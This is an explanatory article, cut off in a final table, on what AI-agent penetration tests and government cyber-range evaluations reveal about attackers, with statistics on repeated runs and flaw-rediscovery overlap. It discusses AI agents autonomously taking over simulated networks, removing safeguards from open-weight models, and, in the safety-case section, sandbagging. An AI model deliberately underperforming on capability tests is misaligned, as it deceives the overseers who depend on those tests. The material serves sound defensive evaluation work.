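# Using AI penetration tests to estimate what an attacker can do

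## What does a defender try to learn by attacking its own systems with AI?

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a computer system to find its weaknesses. Companies used to need human specialists for this, and specialists are scarce. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (Happe, 2025) cites an industry estimate of a global shortage of 4.7 million cybersecurity experts. Since 2023, researchers and security firms have increasingly given this work to AI agents, programs in which a large language model picks commands, runs them and reads the results. Defenders use these tests to find and repair flaws. More and more, they also use the results to estimate what a criminal group or a hostile state could do to them with similar AI, which is much harder to justify.

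Suppose a medical device manufacturer runs an AI agent against its own office network for a weekend. The agent maps the network and tries many approaches but never reaches the customer database. When the head of security reports this to the board, a director asks whether a hostile group with the same model would have failed too.

Boards have reason to ask what an attacker could do to their networks with AI. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, announced that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network without human help (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency, responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which opens by warning that frontier AI "changes the risk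 calculus for all organisations". If an AI test attack on a company's own network fails, whether that should reassure the board depends on what the test measured.

### Tests of systems, of organisations and of models

The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives several definitions of *penetration testing*, and they don't fully agree. One describes evaluators who use "the same tools and techniques used by actual attackers", while another describes assessors "typically working under specific constraints". A test with an attacker's tools provides evidence about attackers, but that evidence is weaker if the tester must keep to agreed hours and leave certain machines alone, since most attackers wouldn't. Under both definitions, the tester examines a system and lists any weaknesses found.

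A red team plays the attacker against a whole organisation, with that organisation's permission. NIST's *red team* entry describes the purpose as showing what a successful attack would do and which defences work. The defending staff are the blue team, and NIST's *Red Team Blue Team Approach* describes them as typically defending "over a significant period of time" in realistic working conditions. So a red-team exercise measures whether anyone notices the intruder and how long it takes to remove them. The manufacturer's weekend test measured neither if the IT staff knew about it and left the agent alone.

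In AI, "red teaming" has a second meaning, which causes confusion. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, uses the term in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) for experts probing a model to see what harmful help it will give. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025), a researcher at the institute, called the term "overloaded" and said his team avoids it.

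A cyber range is a simulated computer network built for practising or measuring attacks. NIST's *Cyber Ranges* describes a copy of an organisation's network, systems and applications, connected to a simulated internet, and lists training and security testing among its uses. AISI builds ranges to measure AI models. It began with capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the player must find a hidden string of text on a vulnerable server. Ghanem explained why it moved on. Most of those puzzles involve only Linux servers, and they consist of a handful of machines that can all connect to one another, with hardly any false trails and no realistic monitoring. On a range with internal firewalls and several operating systems, an agent has to explore, backtrack, and use what it learned in one part of the network in another.

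A capability evaluation uses the network to measure what the model can do. The Frontier Model Forum defines evaluations as "structured tests of model capabilities in a given domain". Developers often run them before adding any safeguards (refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans that limit harmful use), again afterwards, and once more close to release. The score without safeguards estimates the most the model can do, while the score with them estimates what an ordinary customer could get it to do. A reader who confuses the two can badly overestimate what customers can do or underestimate what the model can do.

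### How an AI agent attacks a network

A language model by itself only produces text, so to attack a network it needs a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and a working procedure. The harness first gives the model a goal and a description of the available tools. The model writes a command, and the harness runs it on a machine connected to the target network and returns the output, which the model uses to write the next command. This repeats until the agent reaches the goal or uses up its allowance. According to Happe, two developments made this practical. Tool-calling lets a model invoke outside programs, and structured output lets those programs read the model's replies reliably.

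In AISI's range "The Last Ones", an AI agent carries out a simulated attack on a corporate network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes an agent that alternates between reasoning and acting, using the tools of Kali Linux, a standard toolkit for security testers, and some extra cyber software. Each attempt has a budget of up to 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words), which covers both what the model reads and what it writes. Over such long runs, the harness has to condense the record of earlier work and continue from the shorter version.

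How well a model attacks can vary a good deal with how well its harness does this job. PentestGPT, a 2023 prototype that Happe reviews, came out of the finding that models already had enough knowledge to hack but kept losing track of what they had done, so its designers added a hierarchical to-do list.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI reported that one 100-million-token range run cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an open-weight model.

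Finally, someone has to decide what counts as success. In a capture-the-flag challenge, a program checks whether the text the agent submits matches the flag. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) counts the machines over which the attacker gained full administrative control. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that in Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, the agent had to gain administrative control of the research division's Windows systems. A yes-or-no check loses a lot of information. The manufacturer's test checked only whether the agent reached the customer database, so an agent that took over the payroll server on the way and then stalled would have been recorded as a failure. Evaluators therefore add checkpoints (The Last Ones has 32 steps grouped into nine milestones) and read the logs to see where an agent got stuck.

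### The stages of an intrusion

Security people describe an attack as a sequence. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, work from Google DeepMind, use the seven-stage version that the defence company Lockheed Martin popularised:

1. Reconnaissance: the attacker studies the target.
2. Weaponization: the attacker prepares a malicious tool.
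3. Delivery: the tool reaches the target.
4. Exploitation: the tool takes advantage of a weakness.
5. Installation: the attacker secures a lasting presence.
6. Command and control: the attacker steers the compromised machines from outside.
7. Actions on objectives: the attacker steals, encrypts or destroys whatever the attack was for.

MITRE ATT&CK, a more detailed catalogue, sorts observed attacker behaviour by its immediate purpose. Its categories include initial access, lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others) and exfiltration (getting data out).

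Few tests cover the whole attack sequence. AISI's ranges start after the attacker has gained a foothold, meaning access to one machine or account inside the network, so they don't measure how hard it is to break in. Rodriguez and colleagues found that evaluations concentrated on exploiting vulnerabilities and neglected evasion (avoiding detection) and persistence (keeping access). They recommend looking for bottlenecks, the stages where attackers usually get stuck, because AI that makes a bottleneck easier to get through changes more than AI that speeds up an easy step. What the manufacturer can learn from its test depends on where its agent started. If the agent started outside the network and never got in, the test didn't show what an attacker could do once an employee opens a malicious attachment.

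### From the tester to the adversary

The director wants to reason from one attacker to another. That works if six things are true.

1. The adversary has the same model, and the model behaves the same way for both parties.
2. The adversary's tools, including the harness, are comparable.
3. The adversary knows about as much about the target.
4. The adversary spends a comparable budget.
5. The adversary has similar freedom to act.
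6. The tested system is the real one, in the state in which the adversary will find it.

The probability that an attack succeeds depends on the model, tools, information, budget and freedom the attacker has, and on the system being attacked. The tester observes one outcome, or a few, under a single combination of these six conditions. The director wants to know the probability under a different combination, and nobody at the company knows most of those conditions. A difference in any one of the six can be large enough to make the estimate far too high or far too low.

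Two customers using a model with the same name can see different behaviour. *path to astra* explains that OpenAI's models refuse a broader range of cyber requests from accounts the company judges to be higher risk. AISI ran its Zero Energy tests with the safeguards disabled, so those results describe a version that the public cannot use. If the manufacturer's agent stopped because the model declined to continue, the test measured one AI company's safeguards. An attacker can avoid these safeguards by using an open-weight model, because anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards built into it. AISI found that the leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier.

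The assumption of comparable tools is better supported. In November 2026 the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, and according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the attackers were using agent software "originally designed for red teaming". A defender and an intruder may run the same program and still get different results, because there is no common standard for elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that this makes results hard to compare even between developers.

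Whoever sets up a test chooses how much the tester knows. IEEE's *Penetration Testing* distinguishes black-box tests, in which the tester gets little more than the target's name, from white-box tests, in which the tester gets full documentation, source code and network diagrams. Grey-box tests fall in between. The tester might get an ordinary user account, for example. Real attackers do not fit neatly into these categories. A former administrator may remember some of the network correctly and be wrong about the rest.

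A test's budget includes both the length of each attempt and the number of attempts. When AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on its ranges, the model was still making progress at the 100-million-token limit, and the institute wrote in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that it expected further progress with more tokens. Results also vary by chance from one attempt to the next. Happe describes how the researcher Sean Heelan used an OpenAI model to look for a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it, in the Linux kernel. Heelan ran the same prompt 100 times, and the model found the flaw in eight of those runs. Someone who ran it only once would most likely have concluded that the code was clean or that the model was weak.

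Attackers usually have more freedom to act than defenders. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon, an NCSC official, warned in September 2026 that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Chismon was discussing automated defence, but testers on a live network also face limits. They are not allowed to crash the production line, and they usually are not allowed to touch a supplier's systems. Testers are freer in one respect, because a real attacker has to avoid detection, whereas the ranges on which AISI ran Mythos Preview imposed no penalty for setting off alarms.

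Ranges are weakest on the last assumption, that the tested system is the real one. Zorz notes that Zero Energy, unlike an ordinary company, has no cloud identity services, real users, accumulated old equipment or security staff to respond. The designers had to turn off one family of Windows protections for technical reasons, and a mistake in the router's configuration gave the models a better starting position than intended. The manufacturer came closer to meeting this assumption because it attacked its own live network, though that network will have changed by the time an intruder arrives.

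### The model, the adversary and the target

In public arguments about AI hacking, people often don't distinguish between what a model can do, what an adversary using the model can do, and what will succeed against a particular target.

No single number can describe a model's ability, because it varies with the difficulty of the task. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, reports that the model solved most of the easy challenges in a suite built on real software and hardware and none of the hardest class. Even when a model scores well, the defender still has to decide how to respond. If a model excels at reverse engineering (reconstructing how a program works from its finished form), Rodriguez and colleagues ask whether a company needs better protection for its code, a new incident plan, or nothing at all.

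Model evaluations don't include the human attackers who choose the victim and may step in when the agent is stuck. Attackers' tools, skills and resources vary enormously, so the Frontier Model Forum wants every threat model to state which it assumes, from those of novices up to those of state-backed groups. The direct way to measure how much AI helps a human attacker is a controlled trial that compares people working with AI to people working without it. AISI did not measure this with Zero Energy, though Zorz notes its view that a human steering the agent could improve the results.

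Whether an attack succeeds depends at least as much on the target as on the model. A strong model can fail against a small, well-patched network, and a mediocre one can get in if it finds an exposed password. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations. Martin writes that in most of those cases they got in by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

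## What does a successful or failed test prove about an attacker?

Suppose the medical device manufacturer runs its weekend test again, and this time the agent reaches the customer database. The board has learned that a route to the database existed and that the agent's model, tools, information and budget were enough to find it. Anyone else with the same means and the same freedom to act could have taken that route, so the success gives a lower bound on what such an attacker can do. A better attacker might have reached the database faster or found other routes.

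A failed test is harder to interpret than a successful one. It gives an upper bound on an attacker's ability only if the tester was at least as well equipped as the attacker, and the tester usually can't check that. The agent may have failed because the network is secure, or because its own harness, safeguards or budget limited it.

A successful test carries over to every attacker who has everything the tester had, and a failed test carries over to every attacker who has nothing the tester lacked. This assumes that extra resources never hurt an attacker, who can always leave them unused. Many real attackers fit neither description. Suppose a manufacturer gives its agent network diagrams and an employee's account, while a ransomware group has neither but has a better harness and can keep trying for months. Neither result would show whether the group could get in. If the agent succeeds, it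 may have needed the diagrams, and if it fails, the group might still get in with its better harness.

A company has to decide before the test which result it wants to rely on, because a single test can't make both results informative. If it wants a failure to be reassuring, it should give the agent more than any plausible attacker would have. But if an agent with an administrator's password reaches the database, the board learns very little about what outsiders could do. For a success to be alarming, the agent should have no more than a plausible attacker would have.

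Even under fair conditions, a successful test is limited evidence. If the agent set off every alarm, its success doesn't show that an intruder could take the same route while staff were watching. Once the company closes that route, the success is still good evidence of what attackers can do, but no longer of how secure the network is now.

### The inability argument

AI developers face a problem like the director's. Researchers have written out the reasoning in more detail using safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and railways. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches one that uses an "inability argument", the claim that a model isn't capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues,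 2024) develops the argument for cyberattacks. It defines inability as holding "even absent any safeguards", so a run that ended because the model refused to continue can't support the argument.

Goemans and colleagues' template starts from the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and works down to test scores. The developer lists the ways the model could help someone do harm, picks tasks to represent them, chooses how to run those tasks, and shows that the model scored below a threshold even when the testers got the most out of it. Each step is a premise that can fail, and they call the possible reasons for failure "defeaters".

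Each entry in the list of harms is a "risk model" that combines a type of attacker, a type of attack and a target. In the template's main example, a technical non-expert uses AI to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. Nobody can test every combination, so the developer tests at least the easiest ones, reasoning that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. The more uneven a model's abilities are, the more doubtful this reasoning looks. The list may also be incomplete, because governments keep some attack methods secret. The template relies on the developer to watch for entirely new kinds of attack after release and to withdraw the model if necessary. Goemans and colleagues admit that the harm could occur before the developer responds. The developer can't withdraw an open-weight model, because other people already have copies.

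One proposal uses two sets of capture-the-flag challenges as stand-ins for real attacks, one on finding flaws and one on exploiting them. A model crosses the threshold if it helps non-experts perform as well as cybersecurity apprentices. To set that threshold, the developer needs to know how both groups perform without AI, but volunteers in a study may not try as hard as criminals do. A developer in a hurry to release a model also has a reason to choose tasks that the model does badly on. Separate scores can also miss what a model achieves when it combines its skills.

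The result also depends on how the tester runs the tasks. A model might give modest help to a person using a chat window, but it could give much more to someone with the technical skill to build an agent around it. A developer who tests only the chat window therefore misses the more dangerous use.

The last premise, that the testers drew out everything the model can do, is the hardest to establish and the one that penetration tests most obviously share. At the strictest standard, testers refine prompts, add tools and agent software, and train the model further on relevant examples until more work brings little improvement. Attackers may still know better methods, which they have good reason to keep secret. A state may have a private database of vulnerabilities to train a model on, and no evaluator could match the result. A model could also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.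 Goemans and colleagues treated that as hypothetical in 2024. To allow for attackers' private advantages, they propose setting a threshold low enough to leave a safety margin, but they don't say how large the margin should be.

They also concede that the template treats each claim as simply true or false. Assigning probabilities makes the chain look weaker. If each of the four premises is independently 90% likely to hold, the chance that all four hold is about 66%.

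The director's argument has the same structure, with "no attacker using this AI can reach our customer database" as the top claim. But unlike the developer's argument, it depends on the particular network. After the two OpenAI models took over AISI's Zero Energy range, OpenAI can hardly argue that they are unable to attack a company network. The manufacturer can still argue that they would fail against *its* network, but that depends on the quality of its defences, and it needs tests with models of that strength.

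### What can a run of failures rule out?

Suppose the manufacturer runs its agent 12 times from the same starting point, and it fails every time. If the runs are independent and each has the same probability *p* of success, the probability of 12 failures is (1 − *p*)^12. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the solution to (1 − *p*)^12 = 0.05, which is about 0.22. If the agent's true success rate were above 22% per run, 12 runs would produce at least one success more than 95% of the time. The manufacturer can reasonably rule out those rates, but not lower ones. When every run fails, dividing three by the number of runs approximates the bound. This gives 25% here and gets more accurate as the number of runs grows.

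Suppose the true success rate is 5% per run. A test of 12 runs then has a 54% chance (0.95^12) of finding nothing, while an attacker who makes 50 attempts at the same rate has a 92% chance (1 − 0.95^50) of succeeding at least once. The board would probably see a clean report on a network that such an attacker would very likely enter. Real searches can miss flaws in the same way. In Sean Heelan's 100 runs on Linux code, eight found a flaw that he had already found by hand. At that rate, a tester who stopped after 12 runs would have had a 37% chance of missing it.

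The table gives the upper bound on the success rate for different numbers of failed runs, and the chance that an attacker with that success rate gets in within 50 attempts.

| Failed runs in a row | 95% upper bound on success per run | Attacker's chance over 50 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% | over 99.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 92% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 39% |
| 1,422 | 0.21% | 10% |

To show with this confidence that the attacker's chance is at most 10%, the manufacturer would need 1,422 runs without a success. AISI reported that one range run with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $85, so the full set would cost about $121,000. A large company could afford that, but few would think to spend so much on repeating a test that keeps failing. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) also point out in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that an attacker who cheaply probes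 thousands of targets can profit even with a low chance of success against each one.

A single success is also weak evidence of how often the agent would succeed. If one run in 12 succeeds, the natural estimate of the success rate is 8%, but the 95% lower bound is only 0.4%. The success proves that a route existed, but the company can learn how often the agent would find it again only by running more tests before it fixes the flaw.

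### Why repeated runs of one agent may count for less

All of this arithmetic assumes that the runs are independent, and with a single model and harness they often won't be. An agent that misunderstands a firewall in one run may well misunderstand it in the next. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* gives a small example, in which the company asked two public models to reproduce vulnerabilities that Anthropic's Mythos model had found. On a bug in the operating system OpenBSD, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in all three of its runs, while GPT-5.4 failed in all three. If the outcomes had been six coin tosses, a split that clean would come up one time in 32. A tester with only GPT-5.4 would have put the upper bound on the success rate at 63%, which may be correct for GPT-5.4 but doesn't apply to an attacker using Claude.

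In other tests, a single model's results differ a good deal between runs. PentesterLab (2026) describes an experiment in which the security company Aikido ran ten models three times each against 32 recently disclosed vulnerabilities. The same model gave different answers to the same task, which PentesterLab thinks can be an advantage in vulnerability research because different runs investigate different possibilities. Both patterns are probably common, with a model finding some flaws every time, some occasionally, and some never.

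A calculation shows why the "never" group matters. Suppose there's a 50% chance that the manufacturer's agent can never recognise the way in, and a 50% chance that it succeeds in 10% of runs. The average success rate is 5%, as before. Twelve failures in a row now have a probability of 64%, and they raise the probability that the agent can't recognise the way in from 50% to 78%. An attacker with the same agent and 50 attempts then has only a 22% chance of getting in, compared with 92% if runs were independent. But an attacker whose agent can recognise the way in, and succeeds in 10% of runs, has a 99% chance with the same number of attempts. The failures are therefore better evidence than before about attackers who use the same agent, but still almost no evidence about attackers who use other agents.

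An attacker's earlier attempts can also affect later ones. An intruder who keeps notes on what failed will do better on the thirtieth attempt than on the first, but if the staff notice the first attempt and shut off access, the thirtieth may be hopeless. The 92% figure could therefore be too high or too low, and a test in which every run starts fresh against an unchanging network won't show which.

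### Do two parties with the same AI find the same flaws?

So far we have considered only whether a test breaks in. Defenders also use AI to find and fix flaws. Whether that keeps an attacker out depends on how many of the flaws the attacker finds were also found by the defender.

Suppose a network has 20 flaws, each of which would let an attacker in. The defender's AI finds each flaw with probability 0.8, and the defender fixes whatever it finds. The attacker's AI finds each flaw with probability 0.5. If the two searches are independent, the probability that the defender misses a given flaw and the attacker finds it is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The probability that the attacker has at least one way in is then 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%, even though the defender's AI is better at finding flaws.

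Now suppose that the attacker finds only flaws that the defender also finds. The attacker still finds half of the flaws, and the defender still misses about four. But the attacker has no way in, because the defender has already fixed every flaw the attacker finds. This holds as long as the attacker keeps missing the flaws that the defender missed.

The attacker's chance of getting in depends on the probability that it finds a flaw *given that the defender missed it*. This probability is 0.5 when the two searches are independent and zero when the attacker finds only flaws the defender also found. When it is 0.1, the attacker has a 33% chance of getting in. A defender can't learn this probability just by improving its own search, because the probability depends on how the two searches differ.

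Finding the same flaws as an attacker helps the defender only if the defender repairs them before the attacker uses them. If both find a flaw on the same day, the attacker can use it until the defender patches it.

### How often did people find the same flaws before AI?

Researchers studied this overlap before AI agents existed, mainly because governments wanted to know whether a flaw they kept secret would stay secret. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) examined 2,679 vulnerabilities, almost all of high or critical severity, from the bug records of the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and the encryption library OpenSSL. They counted a vulnerability as rediscovered if a second, separate party reported it before the patch made it public. Of the 2,679, 340 (12.7%) were rediscovered. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android.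 OpenSSL had only two rediscoveries among 57 records.

The true rates were probably higher. Once a patch is out, nobody gains much by reporting the same flaw again, and criminals don't report the flaws they find. The records are also incomplete. Two parties found the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's own list credits only one. Less serious flaws seem easier to find twice. Bugcrowd, a firm that connects companies with bug hunters, told Herr and colleagues that its rediscovery rate was 16.9% for the most severe flaws and 28.1% for the next level down.

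*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon's 2017 study from the US research organisation RAND, reported a lower figure. It covered 207 exploits (working attacks on particular flaws) that a private research group had held at some point between 2002 and 2016. In a typical year, someone else found and published 5.7% of the flaws in the group's stock. The share was 0.87% over 90 days and 40% over the whole 14 years. The flaws stayed unknown to the public for 6.9 years on average.

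This study could count only rediscoveries that became public. Böck objected that nobody can know from such data how many of the flaws an outside party had found, since that would require access to everyone's secret finds. Ablon's own slides describe the overlap between different groups as "a big unknown". The 5.7% is therefore best read as a minimum. The manufacturer needs to know how much secret searches overlap, because its attackers won't publish what they find.

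Still, both studies suggest that skilled people examining the same software mostly found different flaws. If that were true of defenders and attackers today, a defender's repairs would remove only a modest part of the flaws an attacker had found.

### Duplicate reports in 2026

In 2026, people who maintain widely used software began to report that different researchers were sending them the same vulnerabilities. Willison (2026) reproduced a message by Willy Tarreau, who works on the security list of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Two years earlier, the list had received two or three reports a week. By spring it was receiving five to ten a day, most of them correct. Tarreau wrote that duplicates now arrived daily, "something that never happened before". In May, Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, called the list almost unmanageable. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linus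 Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux*, he attributed this to researchers running the same AI tools on the same code. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, listed the same problem and cause in an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026).

The kernel project has changed its rules as a result. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* tells reporters to treat any bug they found with AI as public, since such bugs surface "simultaneously across multiple researchers, often on the same day". If several researchers have found a bug, attackers probably have too, and secrecy only delays the repair. Reporters must still keep any working demonstration of the bug private. By contrast, in older data studied by Herr and colleagues, only 20 of 77 rediscovered Android flaws had their second report in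 the same month as the first.

Valsorda (2026), who used to lead security for the programming language Go, argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* that confidential reports have lost much of their value because attackers "can ask their own LLM". On this view, what a defender's AI finds is already a fair guide to what an attacker's AI will find.

Duplicates are weaker evidence for this than they look, because they also arise by chance when many people are searching. Suppose the kernel had 1,000 flaws that AI tools could find, all equally easy, and 50 reports arrived in a week, each from someone searching at random. The chance of at least one duplicate that week would be 71%, even though any two reports would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching. But chance alone would produce only about one duplicate pair a week, and Tarreau was seeing duplicates every day, so the tools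 do seem to steer people towards the same flaws. A defender needs to know what share of the flaws found by one searcher another would also have found, which the duplicates don't show.

One experiment measured the overlap between models' findings more directly, and it was small. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a test in which the security company Echo had Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and the open-weight GLM-5.3 search the same three open-source projects with the same harness. After removing repeats, false alarms and flaws that an attacker couldn't reach, Echo had 121 potential issues. Of these, 100 were found by only one of the three models, 20 by two models and one by all three.

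The three models found 143 potential issues in total, counting an issue once for each model that found it, or about 48 per model. A pair of models shared about eight issues on average. An attacker using a different model from the defender's would therefore find an average of about 40 potential issues that the defender had missed. Many would be minor. Echo confirmed 31 of the 121 distinct issues as highly severe, so if those are spread evenly, about ten of the 40 would be serious.

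Some of the disagreement may be chance, since one model's answers also vary between runs. A second run of Mythos might have missed some of what the first one found. But Echo's test is compatible with the maintainers' complaints, because people often find the same bugs when they run the same popular tool on the same code, and may rarely do so when they run different models. Valsorda's attacker can ask an LLM, but it may be a different one from the defender's.

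### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

Overlap has another use, which is to estimate how many flaws are still undiscovered. Biologists count fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, letting them go and catching a second batch. If a third of the second batch carry marks, the first batch was probably about a third of all the fish. The method is called capture-recapture. With *n*1 flaws found by one tester, *n*2 by another and *m* by both, the estimated total is:

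*N* ≈ *n*1 × *n*2 / *m*

Suppose the manufacturer's agent finds 16 flaws, a second tester finds 10, and 8 are on both lists. The estimated total is 16 × 10 / 8 = 20. The two testers have found 18 different flaws, so about two remain undiscovered.

The formula works if one tester finding a flaw doesn't make the other more likely to find it. Suppose the second tester uses the same AI as the first and finds only flaws that the first also finds. All 10 of the second tester's flaws are then on both lists, and the estimate is 16 × 10 / 10 = 16. The company concludes that it has found everything, but four of the network's 20 flaws are still open. Correlation between testers makes *m* too large and *N* too small, and the error grows as the testers become more alike.

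Two testers' results can be correlated even if they work separately, because some flaws are easier for everyone to find. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, of which 50 are easy and 50 are hard. Each tester has a 90% chance of finding each easy flaw and a 10% chance of finding each hard one. Each tester then finds about 50 flaws, and about 41 of those are found by both. The formula estimates 61 flaws in total. Since the testers have found 59 different flaws between them, the company would expect two more to remain, when there are actually 41.

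Echo's figures allow a rough estimate of the same kind. If the three models found similar numbers of issues, an average of 48 per model and eight shared by each pair gives a total of about 300 potential issues in the three projects, of which the models found 121. Mythos found more than the others, which would lower the estimate somewhat. The true number would be higher if the models tend to find the same issues, and lower if they specialise in different kinds of flaw. The estimate is crude, but it suggests that three strong models together found fewer than half of the issues that models of this kind can find. It doesn't include flaws that no such model could recognise.

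### Shared blind spots

There are reasons to think such flaws exist. In *The Symmetry Problem*, an essay for the security firm NCC Group, van der Baan (2026) argues that attackers' and defenders' AI tools miss the same things because they learned from the same material. Bug reports, conference talks and public vulnerability databases record flaws that somebody found and published. They contain many standard errors, such as a website that passes a visitor's text straight into a database command, but much less about flaws in *business logic*, where the software runs exactly as written but the rules are wrong. For instance, an application might show one customer another customer's invoice because its developers never made it check who owns the invoice. No request looks malformed, so a tool has to account for the application's purpose to detect the flaw.

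van der Baan cites a comparison in which AI testers succeeded about 87% of the time on known types of flaw and about 13% of the time under realistic, unfamiliar conditions. Google's bug-finding system Big Sleep is another example. Its confirmed finds in 2024 were all errors in how programs handle memory. Much of this evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, and models have improved so much since then that the 13% is probably out of date. The point about training material doesn't depend on the exact figure, though. If both sides' tools are weak on business logic, a human attacker who understands the company's billing system faces no competition there, and the company's AI tests will keep coming back clean.

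Echo's results don't contradict van der Baan's claim, which is about whole types of flaw. The models presumably learned from much the same public material and found very different individual flaws, but they could still all have missed the same types. An overlap study can't show whether they did, because flaws that every model misses don't appear in its data. A company can look for those flaws by having human testers attack the same system, or by planting flaws of each type and counting how many the AI finds.

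The easier it is for attackers to use a different model, the less time a shared blind spot protects a defender, and switching models currently looks easy. In Echo's test, the search with GLM-5.3 cost about $22 and the one with GPT-5.6 Sol about $30, against $303 for Mythos, and GLM-5.3 found valid issues that Mythos had missed. SRLabs' *Beyond Fable* reports that a much smaller model running on a laptop produced about as many findings as large cloud models on two applications, including some that the other models did not report. Defenders can use the same range of models at the same price, and Echo's results are a good reason to run several.

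An attacker may not need a different model to find a flaw that the test missed. A model sometimes misses a flaw because it didn't examine the right code, and it may detect the flaw once someone directs it there. AISLE's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes giving small, cheap open-weight models the relevant code from vulnerabilities that Anthropic had showcased. The models recovered much of the same analysis. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* reports a test in which the open-weight model Qwen 3.6 picked out the right function in one of eight attempts. When Semgrep gave the models single functions to examine, Qwen matched the best commercial models in six of eight attempts. If the manufacturer's agent missed a flaw because it never opened the right file, an attacker with the same agent and a rough idea of where to look might find it on the first attempt.

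## What have AI agents achieved against test networks and real ones?

AISI has tested successive models against the same simulated networks, so its results show how far AI agents can get and how quickly that is changing. One of these networks, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take people about 20 hours. In AISI's April 2026 tests, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish all 32, in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

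In a later round, Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Mythos Preview's rise from three to six could be luck: if its true success rate was 45% both times, two sets of ten runs would differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. But it also finished Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts. In April it had got stuck in the ordinary IT part of that network. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 have since completed nearly all of The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

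AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete unaided. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. If the length doubles every 4.7 months, an attacker whose model is six months newer than the tester's can complete tasks about 2.4 times as long.

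AISI concluded from Mythos Preview's success on The Last Ones that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

### Zero Energy

AISI's next ranges were harder, and Zero Energy is the hardest. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with three separately managed Windows environments for corporate, management and research systems. According to Zorz, the range's protections include a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and endpoint protection (software on each machine that looks for malicious activity). The security firm SpecterOps helped build the range, and the NCSC helped review its design. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the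 work took five months.

Unlike The Last Ones, which contains a chain of weaknesses planted for the agent to find, Zero Energy has no planted route. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the aim as testing whether a model can discover and exploit a route by itself. The agents started on a machine connected to the network, without any passwords for its Windows systems, and received a goal but no advice on how to reach it.

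GPT-6.2 Astra took over the research systems in all 12 of its runs. The median run lasted 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, and its median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

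GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, which puts the 95% lower bound on its success rate at 78% under the conditions of the test. AISI saw the two successful models form hypotheses, test them with experiments, and build or repair their own tools. No model had done this on AISI's earlier ranges. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

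Those conditions differ from a real attack in many ways. The table lists the differences that Zorz reports and shows whether each probably raises or lowers the estimate.

| Condition on Zero Energy | As an estimate of a real attacker's success, the result is probably |
|---|---|
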